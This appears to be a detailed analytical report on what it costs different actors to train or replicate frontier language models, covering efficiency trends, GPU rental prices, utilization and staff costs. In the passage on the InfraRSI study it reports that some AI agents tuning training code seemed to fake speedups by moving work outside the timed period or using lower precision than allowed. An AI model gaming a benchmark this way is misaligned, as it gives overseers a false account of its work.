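The best-known estimate of h is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Anson Ho and colleagues obtained it in 2024 from 231 language models produced between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this estimate with newer ones and finds that they differ by an order of magnitude. Parker Whitfill and colleagues used a faster rate in 2025, equivalent to halving every 6.5 months.

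In a study from the same year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained older model designs with and without individual improvements, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of frontier models. The improvements they studied had made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. But a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale.

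The estimates imply very different requirements for matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro a year after its release:

| | Time for the requirement to halve | Q after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 6.5 months (2.3–12.4) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains at any scale only | About 8 years | 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The last row is too pessimistic for most replications of a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues' full factor of 6,930 means that the compute required halves every 10 months, which is well within Ho and colleagues' interval. A startup that tries to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro would get most of the benefit that depends on scale, because its training run is large even though the organisation is small. Actors who train small models would get much less of it. It is also risky to extrapolate the 8.4-month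 figure over many years, because a replication that needs less and less compute gradually becomes a small run, which benefits less.

GPT-2 offers a rough check at small scale. If OpenAI trained it at 30% utilization on third-generation TPUs, which peak at 123 trillion FLOP per second, training took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Karpathy's 2026 model needed about one-eighteenth as much. The compute needed therefore halved every 20 months over seven years, which is slower than any rate in Ho and colleagues' interval but much faster than halving every eight years. This comparison covers only one model and one test score, and Karpathy had tuned the recipe beforehand, but it suggests that small-scale actors get a real share of the gains.

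Ho and colleagues' trend measures how well models predict text, so it also misses most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though its data are limited and the size of the effect varies between tests. A team matching an older model trained without these methods could benefit from this reduction, but a team replicating DeepSeek-V4-Pro couldn't, because that model already uses them.

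The trend that Ho and colleagues measured already includes the scaling-law gain from better balancing model size and data, so an estimator who divides GPT-3's Q by 1.6 for that gain and then applies the full trend from 2020 counts it twice. The trend also reflects what the whole field has learned, and how much of that an actor can use depends on its team's skill.

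## What the hardware costs different actors

An estimator who knows how many GPU-hours a run takes also needs P, the price of each hour. Actors can pay very different amounts for the same chip. A developer that owns its chips pays for the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. One that rents usually pays less per hour on a long contract than on demand.

### Three prices for one GPU-hour

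To price owned chips, Cottier and colleagues work out what it costs to buy and install a chip, then how much of that value the run uses up. Accountants call this amortising the purchase. A complete A100 server costs 1.66 times as much as the chips inside it, and the equipment that connects the servers takes about 19% of the cost of the whole cluster. To include that equipment, they multiply the server price by 1 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.23, which is a networking overhead of 23%. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, so:

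> installed cost = $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600

They assume that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. After a year and a half, the installed A100 is worth about $18,900. From then on, training costs:

> $18,900 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ $0.69 per GPU-hour

The rate is 0.32 rather than 0.28 because the value falls continuously, so each month's loss is a share of a slightly smaller amount than the month before. Electricity is an additional cost and averages 9% of the total.

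The cloud method is simpler and multiplies GPU-hours by a rental price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that this price already covers electricity and networking. Adding the 23% to a rental price therefore counts networking twice. They use the price for a three-year commitment by default, even for shorter runs, because cloud companies often quoted them prices well below the listed ones.

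Estimates of the cost of GPT-4's final training run vary several-fold depending on the method. The cloud figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*. The on-demand figure is a rough extrapolation that assumes the 65% discount for a three-year commitment given in Cottier's 2022 study.

| Way of counting | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Depreciation and electricity | $40 million |
| Cloud rental at long-commitment prices | $78 million |
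| Cloud rental on demand | About $220 million |
| Buying the whole cluster | $800 million |

Across the frontier models in the study, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those based on depreciation and electricity. As with GPT-3, cloud prices overestimate what developers with their own chips or private agreements pay. But part of the gap comes from real costs that the depreciation method omits, such as data centre buildings, maintenance staff and interest on loans. It also counts only the hours a run uses, whereas cloud companies have to charge customers enough to cover idle hours. An actor that builds its own cluster also has all these costs, so it should expect to pay more than depreciation and electricity.

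The average also hides large differences between developers. Stanford HAI puts Gemini Ultra at $191 million, more than six times the $30 million that Cottier and colleagues get from depreciation and electricity. Google trained it on its own TPUs, which the study estimates cost Google only about $5,000 each. That estimate is very uncertain because Google had not sold any TPUs at the time, so there were no purchase prices to use. Even for models trained on GPUs, the study's 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12–160 million for GPT-4.

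### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month because most of them negotiate contracts privately and posted prices often lag behind. A one-year contract cost $2.10–2.70 per hour in April 2026, the last month in the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

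Later figures come from other measures. The trading platform Ornn put H100 rental at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

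For a run of one million H100-hours, the hourly price in dollars is also the cost in millions. The SemiAnalysis figures here are midpoints of ranges:

| Date | Type of price | H100 price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract | $3.05 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| October 2025 | On demand | $2.60 |
| April 2026 | One-year contract | $2.40 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn's cloud price | $2.69 |
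| 7 September 2026 | Ornn's cloud price | $3.28 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | On demand, median advertised | $3.53 |

These measures differ too much to form a single trend, but the date of an estimate matters a lot even within one measure. At one-year contract prices, moving an estimate from October 2025 to April 2026 raises the cost by 41% for the same actor, model and chips. An estimator who expected prices to fall by 28% a year would have forecast $1.45 for April 2026, which is 40% too low.

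The price an actor pays on a long contract depends on when it signed. A startup that signed for a year in October 2025 was still paying $1.70 in September 2026, when a newcomer faced Ornn's $3.28. Two equally skilled teams could therefore train the same model in the same month, with one paying almost twice as much as the other. This difference, much of which is due to luck, is part of the spread around an average over actors.

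The rise in rents also casts doubt on the depreciation method. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) prices an H100 at $33,000. With Cottier and colleagues' factors, the chip costs about $66,600 installed and is worth $21,500 three and a half years after its release. By this method, an hour of training on it in March 2026 cost its owner a little under $0.90, including electricity. Yet the chip could earn $2.35 per hour on a one-year contract, or $20,600 a year, which is almost its full estimated value. It had evidently lost much less value than the method assumes. An owner that could have rented it out gave up $2.35 for each hour of training, regardless of the cost recorded in its accounts.

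### Commitment length and newer chips

Large contracts show how much a long commitment can save. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compare prices per megawatt of data centre capacity. SemiAnalysis gives 50 megawatts as roughly enough for 24,000 GB300 chips, one of Nvidia's newer models, which allows a rough conversion into GPU-hours:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Approximate price per GB300-hour |
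|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.45 |

The short contracts cost two to four times as much per hour as the five-year ones. The comparison is rough because megawatts aren't counted the same way in every contract, and market prices may have changed between signings.

A newer chip can have a higher hourly price without being more expensive to train on, because the cost equation divides P by the chip's speed. In September 2026, Ornn's price for the B200, the main successor to the H100, was $6.75 per hour, about twice the H100's. The B200's peak speed is a little more than twice the H100's, so at equal utilization the two chips cost about the same per FLOP. The H200 cost 39% more than the H100 but has the same peak speed, so its extra memory would have to raise utilization by 39% to make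 up for the price.

By late November, the direction of rental prices was less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centres, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In the week to 28 November, the B300's rental price fell 5.7%, but the B200's rose 4.7% and the H100's also rose (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). For a run in 2027, a range that allows prices to move either way is safer than extending the rise of early 2026.

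### Finding enough connected chips

A listed price is useful only if the actor can rent enough chips at that price in one place. A run of one million GPU-hours takes six weeks on 1,000 H100s but 21 months on 64. Cheap chips scattered across many data centres are a poor substitute, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

In early 2026, even 64 connected H100s were hard to find. About half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had none left, and buyers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. On-demand listings are especially misleading in a shortage, since many providers keep the posted price fixed for months, even when they have nothing left to rent. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* lists H100 prices from $1.38 to about $12 per hour, but an actor that needs thousands of connected chips can't assume it will get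 the low end.

Leading labs largely avoid this problem by reserving capacity years ahead. According to SemiAnalysis, they dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 chips, and they help design the clusters. They also renew their contracts for older chips, which keeps those chips off the market.

The shortage lasted into September, when *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero". It counted 323 providers and reviewed 77, of which only 19 earned a medal rating. An actor that settles for a worse provider may save on P but lose the savings to crashes and slow connections. By December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described startups quietly looking for others to take over capacity they had rented. So a team that found no capacity in March may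 have had several offers nine months later.

It is better to estimate chip availability separately than to represent scarcity as a high price. An analyst can estimate the probability that an actor gets the chips by a certain date, then the cost if it does. This distinguishes a startup that can afford the run with its $10 million but has no cluster from one that can't afford the run, though neither can train the model this month.

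### Older and restricted chips

An actor that can't get the newest chips may still be able to buy older ones. Malagon and colleagues estimate what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a model with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They get $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with the older A100s. The low figure in each range is for a 150-day run and the high figure for a 90-day run, which needs more chips.

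Most of the gap between the two chips comes from the number format. Malagon and colleagues use the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, about 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, and the A100's with 16-bit numbers, 312 trillion. The A100 has no comparable 8-bit mode, so a team that can train reliably in 8-bit would see the full gap. A team that needs 16-bit numbers would get half the speed from its H100s and have to buy twice as many, for $17–28 million. The A100s would then cost only about 17% more than the H100s.

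They also assume 55% utilization, more than the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. They say their costs include a 16% import duty in Brazil, but the totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical. With the duty, the 90-day H100 cluster would cost Brazil about $16 million instead of $13.8 million.

At this scale, export controls weren't an obstacle for either country, since even the largest cluster needs only about 2,200 chips. Chinese developers face much tighter limits. Black-market prices in China for export-restricted chips more than doubled between January and June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely in data centres across Southeast Asia, but Parekh describes new restrictions on that access. These restrictions may free up chips for American labs, which would lower P for them while raising it for Chinese developers,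 widening the spread.

Domestic chips are the other option. In September 2026, Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese price-reporting company, began publishing a daily rental index that includes Huawei's Ascend 910B and the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules. *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026) explains that the index converts each chip into H100 equivalents so that buyers can compare prices. This makes it a reasonable starting point for P in China. However, the company's chief analyst describes transaction prices there as opaque, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*. A single conversion rate also doesn't account for how well a particular team's software runs on Huawei's chips, so the estimator still has to judge that through utilization.

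### Donated chips

Some teams pay nothing for their chips, as with GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. BLOOM's final run took 1.16 million A100-hours and 37% of the project's energy. Cottier and colleagues use that share to attribute about $1.2 million of the project's €3 million public grant to the final run, which lies between their two estimates:

| Way of counting BLOOM's final run | Total | Per GPU-hour |
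|---|---|---|
| What the team paid | $0 | $0 |
| Depreciation and electricity | $0.8 million | $0.69 |
| Share of the grant | $1.2 million | $1.03 |
| Cloud rental | $2.0 million | $1.71 |

A price of zero is right for working out how much money the team had to raise. To estimate how many such teams could exist, P should be the value of what the sponsor gives up, because sponsors have a limited number of chips to give away. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, that value is little more than the cost of electricity. In a shortage like that of 2026, it is close to the market rent, and sponsors will probably donate less.

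### The cost of a run and the money needed to start it

Only about a twentieth of the GPT-4 cluster's $800 million purchase price counts towards the cost of the final training run, because OpenAI and Microsoft could keep using the chips afterwards. But the full amount had to be funded before the run could begin.

The figures for Brazil and Mexico are purchase costs too. If the hardware loses 28% of its value each year, the clusters lose much less than their full price during training:

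| Cluster | Length of run | Purchase cost | Value lost during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 90 days | $13.8 million | $1.1 million |
| H100 | 150 days | $8.3 million | $1.0 million |
| A100 | 90 days | $32.3 million | $2.5 million |
| A100 | 150 days | $19.3 million | $2.4 million |

A longer run reduces the capital needed by 40% but barely changes the cost of the run itself, since the number of GPU-hours stays the same. Malagon and colleagues recommend longer training times as a way for countries to cope with limited hardware. This makes sense for a government with a fixed equipment budget, but it wouldn't save much for a lab that already owns the chips.

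Renters face a similar difference. In October 2025, a startup that rented 1,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 per GPU-hour committed to paying $14.9 million, and such contracts typically required about 25% in advance, or $3.7 million. A run of one million GPU-hours would have used only $1.7 million of that. On demand, at $2.60 per GPU-hour, the same run would have cost $2.6 million with no obligation beyond it. The annual contract was cheaper only if the startup could use the chips for at least eight months of the year, or rent them out when it didn't need them.

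A short contract also costs less in total for an actor that wants to rent one of the largest clusters, train one model and stop. At the prices Cape Fear Advisors give, 50 megawatts cost about $500 million for three months on a short contract and at least $2.4 billion over a full five-year term. The five-year contract has a much lower hourly price, but its total cost is about five times as high.

The right price therefore depends on what the actor already has and what it will do with the chips afterwards:

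| Actor | Price to use for the run | Money or access it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with its own chips | Depreciation and electricity, or market rent if the chips have another paying use | Little more, since it has already bought the chips |
| Startup with steady work for the chips | One- to three-year contract | The advance payment, and enough income to cover the full term |
| Small team that needs one run | On-demand or short-contract price | A provider with enough connected chips |
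| University with a sponsor | Zero for its own budget, or the sponsor's cost for a wider estimate | A sponsor with spare chips |
| Government building its own cluster | Depreciation, electricity, buildings and staff | The full purchase price |
| Chinese developer without enough Nvidia chips | Chinese rent per H100 equivalent | Enough domestic or permitted chips |

For a government, the cost of the run also depends on whether it has a use for the cluster afterwards. If Mexico bought the 90-day H100 cluster and kept it busy for years, the first model's share of the hardware cost would be about $1.1 million. If the chips sat unused after the run, that share would be the full $13.8 million, minus whatever the government could get by selling them.

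## How a team's skill changes the cost

Two actors that pay the same price for the same chips can need very different numbers of GPU-hours. A skilled team can raise U, and it can also lower Q by using a better recipe that reaches the same performance with less training compute. But skilled people are expensive, so part of the savings on chips goes to their pay.

### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

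A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, or the entire memory of 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. The intermediate results of the calculation need space as well. So the team has to split the work, and it can do this in several ways:

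| Way of splitting | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of each batch of text | Corrections to the parameters, once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Results at the boundaries between groups of layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Tokens, which travel to the chips that hold their experts |

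Large runs combine these methods, and the best combination depends on the model and the cluster. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a tool that lists the possible layouts for a given number of chips and predicts the utilization and memory use of each.

Much of the difficulty is that some chips can exchange data far faster than others. The American startup Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 chips. Each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with others in its rack, but the network between racks carries only 0.05 terabytes per second per chip in each direction. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the team therefore kept chips in the same rack when they shared the work of a single layer or divided a layer's experts among them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning machines at random on a 512-chip cluster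 can make a run two to three times slower.

Memory limits also slow training. Recalculating all the intermediate results to save memory adds about two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six. Reflection had enough memory to avoid this in pre-training.

Other losses are harder to foresee. Reflection found that a routine for rescaling the numbers inside the model was occupying so much of each chip that communication had to wait. Switching to another version of the routine shortened each training step by 10%. If that held for the whole run, it saved about 280,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at a three-year contract rate of roughly $4.75 per GB300-hour.

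### Utilization in published runs

Google reported that PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, reached 46% utilization counting only the operations that training requires, and 58% including recalculated ones. The cost equation should use the lower figure, since Q excludes recalculated operations.

The table compares PaLM and GPT-NeoX-20B with later models. The figure for Llama 3.1 comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The figures for the other later models come from their developers' own reports: *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without dangerous text; *Apertus* (2025), on a Swiss language model; *Mecellem Models* (2026), on Turkish legal models; *EngGPT2* (2026), on an Italian language model; and *Cosmos 3* (2026), on Nvidia models that generate images and video.

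| Model | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | 37.5% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPUs | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | H100s | 56% |
| Apertus 70B | Up to 4,096 GH200s | About 32%, calculated from its FLOP and GPU-hours |
| Mecellem | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% |
| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Cosmos 3, smaller and larger model | 1,024 and 2,048 GB200s | 23% and 30% |
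| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

The models differ in architecture and size, so this isn't a ranking of skill. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently. *InfraRSI* (2026), a study of automated tuning, started from 25% and 29% utilization on two ordinary models but only 6% and 9% on two mixture-of-experts models. The larger Cosmos model also keeps each chip busier than the smaller one.

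Mecellem and *Deep Ignorance* offer the closest thing to a comparison of teams, because both trained fairly small models on H100s. The *Deep Ignorance* team, which included members of EleutherAI, got almost three times as much out of each chip. Some of that gap probably reflects experience, but one of the Mecellem models has only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on as many as 400 chips, so each chip had little work to do.

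Beam's utilization fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. Reflection's count of useful operations omits attention, so the chips did more work than these figures suggest. The six-FLOP rule also omits attention, so an estimator who uses it to calculate Q should still use the low figures.

The peak speed used to calculate a percentage must also match the F in the cost equation. *Deep Ignorance* gives its 558 trillion FLOP per second as 56% of the H100's rated peak, or as 70% of the highest speed anyone is likely to reach in practice. Combining the 70% with the rated peak would make the run look 20% cheaper than it was. For the GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second, while the Cosmos figures imply about 2,250. *Format-Aware Fusion* also notes that a run using 4-bit numbers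 can exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak.

For a mixture-of-experts model on recent chips, 20% utilization seems a more realistic central value than the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical of large runs. An inexperienced team could easily do worse, especially on new hardware. When the startup Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 new B300s, early test versions of PyTorch didn't fully support the chip and later ones ran more slowly on it, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). At Ornn's September 2026 prices, a team that reached 40% utilization on H100s but only 21% on B200s would have paid about 70% more per FLOP on the B200s.

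### What higher utilization is worth

Take a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP, trained on H100s at $2.40 per hour, the one-year contract price in April 2026:

| Utilization | GPU-hours | Cost of an uninterrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 million | $3.4 million |
| 40% | 0.70 million | $1.7 million |
| 60% | 0.47 million | $1.1 million |

Raising hardware utilization from 20% to 40% saves $1.7 million, but raising it from 40% to 60% saves only about $0.6 million. A weak team can therefore save much more through better engineering than a strong one can. If the experiments before the final run use the same software, they will cost less too.

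Cottier and colleagues put the median pay of research staff at $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits. At that rate, a saving of $1.7 million would pay about five engineers for a year. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same improvement saves $17 million, enough to pay about fifty. A large lab can therefore justify hiring specialists that a startup with one small run can't.

### How much compute developers need for the same score

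Utilization doesn't measure the quality of the recipe (the data, model design and settings). In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much that quality differs between developers.

The researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They left out reasoning models. For each model, they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and training compute calculated by the six-FLOP rule. For some of the large proprietary models, the parameter and token counts were estimates by outsiders.

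Their regression explains the score s (the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing) by training compute C, the release period and the developer:

> ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The remainder is whatever is specific to one model. Ten times as much compute raises the left side by 0.789, so a developer effect of v is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(v ÷ 0.789). Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which makes its compute about 60 times as effective as that of small developers, the comparison group.

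The study's coefficients and standard errors give these results for all ten developers. The 90% ranges treat the 0.789 as exact:

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 0.8–7× |
| Meta | 4.8× | 1.3–18× |
| Google | 6.2× | 2.4–16× |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0× | 2.7–18× |
| Anthropic | 8.7× | 0.4–210× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 0.4–290× |
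| xAI | 13× | 0.4–480× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 11–49× |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | 40–92× |
| Nvidia | 61× | 44–86× |

The data are compatible with DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI having no advantage. Even Microsoft's range is too narrow, because the estimate of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.192. Microsoft's effect would be a factor of 27 if the true value were one standard error higher, and about 230 if it were one standard error lower.

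Developer effects account for 14% of the variation in scores, while training compute accounts for 32%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Their results suggest that a good training recipe matters most to an actor who wants a small model of moderate ability.

### Why the largest figures don't measure skill alone

Much of Microsoft and Nvidia's apparent lead may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by larger models. The study deliberately counts access to these larger models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", but its compute figures don't include the compute used for them.

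For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B appears in the study as the most compute-efficient model from a major developer to pass a certain score, with only 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 300 times as much. An actor who starts from scratch has to pay to train both models.

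The results also depend on the benchmark. Training on text that resembles exam questions will raise an MMLU-Pro score more than it raises general ability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult mathematics problems, the differences between models from the same developer became much larger, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

Microsoft's lead also depends heavily on small models. In the full sample, its compute is about 27 times as effective as DeepSeek's. When the regression includes only the larger half of the major developers' models, the ratio falls to 1.3. But that half has only 61 models and gives some absurd results. Nvidia drops from first place to last, behind every other developer by a factor of more than 20,000. No difference in skill could be that large, so the estimates for large models are too unstable to use in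 a cost equation.

Compute efficiency varies almost as much among one developer's models as it does between developers. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If these differences are roughly lognormal, about a third of models differ from their developer's average by more than a factor of four. Some of this variation is deliberate, since developers specialise models for different tasks, and some comes from fine-tuning. Still, the variation makes a developer's record a weak predictor of its next model's efficiency.

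For a replication from scratch, the middle of the table is a better guide than the top. The developers there, Meta, Google and Qwen, are about 5 to 7 times as efficient as small developers. These figures also include help from teacher models and specialised data, so they are probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of skill than to a central estimate.

A small developer can sometimes nearly match a model trained with far more compute. InfiX AI trained InfiX-V1, which has 14.4 billion active parameters, on 13.4 trillion tokens. This takes at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports the developer's own tests of both models before post-training, in which InfiX-V1 averaged 80.6 on 23 benchmarks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 80.9.

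InfiX AI started with a smaller model and enlarged it four times during training. In its experiments, one increase in depth cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by about 20%, so most of the eightfold difference must come from elsewhere. The training data are a likely source. A stronger model had corrected some of the texts, and InfiX-V1's compute total leaves out the computing behind those corrections. InfiX-V1 still scored lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 84.5 against 89.0.

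### What the staff cost

GPT-3 had a team of 25 people and OPT-175B a team of 11, both small by later standards. GPT-4 had 284 contributors and Google's Gemini had 941, though many of them spent only a small part of their time on the model.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a 90% interval of 5–80%. By that assumption, GPT-4's 284 contributors amount to about 57 full-time staff, who would cost $19 million a year at the median pay. For Gemini, they assumed a separate share for each kind of contributor, down to about 1% for the largest group.

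Research staff account for 29–49% of development cost in the study when equity is included, and between about 20% and 33% when it is excluded (the study gives the low end as 19% in one place and 21% in another). Gemini Ultra has the highest share, partly because Google's own chips cost it so little.

Whether to count company shares as part of staff costs depends on the purpose of the estimate. They don't come out of a lab's cash budget, but they are a real cost to its owners. A university or government agency has no shares to offer, so it has to pay more in cash, find people who will accept less, or work with a company.

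The shares also assume that the developer owns its chips. At rental prices, which are about twice as high on average, the same staff would account for only 17–32% of the total. Estimating staff costs directly from headcount, pay and project length is therefore safer than adding a fixed percentage to the computing bill.

### Buying or automating skill

A new team no longer has to write its training software from scratch. Reflection and InfiX AI built their systems on the open-source Megatron-LM, and the Mecellem team used software from the same family. Arcee used a modified version of TorchTitan, another open-source program, on clusters that the company Prime Intellect managed for it. An actor can therefore buy some of the skill along with the chips, in which case that skill is counted in P.

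Free software doesn't guarantee high utilization, as Mecellem's 19–21% shows. Somebody still has to adapt it to the model and the cluster, and AI agents can now do part of this work. The agent in *InfraRSI* changes settings and rewrites code, measures the effect, and uses the result to choose its next change. On four training tasks, it raised average utilization from 17.4% to 30.0% and made training 1.83 times as fast. On the same tasks, a general coding agent made training 1.37 times as fast, and a program that could change only the settings made it 1.23 times as fast.

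The agents' work needed close checking. Some agents appeared to speed up training by moving work outside the timed period or by using less precise numbers than the task allowed. Automatic checks rejected 400 of the 1,212 stored trials, mostly because the training had crashed or failed to finish. The tests used only 8 to 16 chips, so they don't show how well such an agent would handle communication problems in a cluster of thousands.

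Tuning a working program is easier than reproducing a result from a paper. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 machine learning papers from a 2025 conference and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The difficulty depended on what the paper's authors had released:

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
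|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code, but no trained model | Train the model again | 27% |
| No code | Write the program from the paper | 15% |

For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human researcher who had earlier reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The papers were different and he had no comparable limit on computing, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how far agents lag behind people. Also, none of the four agents used one of the strongest models of 2026, and each had only one attempt per paper.

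The agents' failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so a lack of computing wasn't what held them back. On the largest tasks, with 96 H100-hours available, the agents used 6% of that and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

Replicating a frontier run is closest to the hardest group of tasks in the test because developers keep their code private, and it is even harder because they keep their data private too. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization also takes over 7,000 times as many GPU-hours as the biggest task in the test. With a 27% success rate, a team could afford to let an agent retry a task that costs at most $200, but not a final training run that costs millions.

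For now, it seems reasonable to assume that agents can raise a team's utilization, but not that they have the judgement to run a whole project. If the startup in the earlier example got the full 1.83-fold speedup on both its final run and its experiments, its utilization would rise from 25% to 46%. Its project cost would fall from $24 million to $13 million, which is still more than four times what the lab pays.

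## Experiments before the final run, and what followers can skip

In the earlier example, the experiment multiplier K is 4 for the startup and 2.5 for the lab, but these values are only illustrative. Evidence on real values is scarce. Developers sometimes publish what a final run cost, but rarely what they spent before it.

### What K contains

Before the final run, a team trains many small models to compare designs, data and settings. In a typical experiment, called an ablation, the team removes or changes one part of the recipe and measures the effect. Promising results at small scale sometimes fail at large scale, as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* warns, so the team also needs some larger trial runs. It also uses compute to generate training data, evaluate models, and train models that it never releases.

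Headline figures probably leave out the cost of experiments because it is hard to assign to a particular model. A final run has a start date, an end date and a known number of chips, but an experiment may contribute to several later models or to none. The developer would have to decide how much of its cost to assign to each model.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known headline figure is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for DeepSeek-V3, its 671-billion-parameter model from December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with export rules:

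| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million from the model's size and data, only 10% less. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, so W was probably close to 1.

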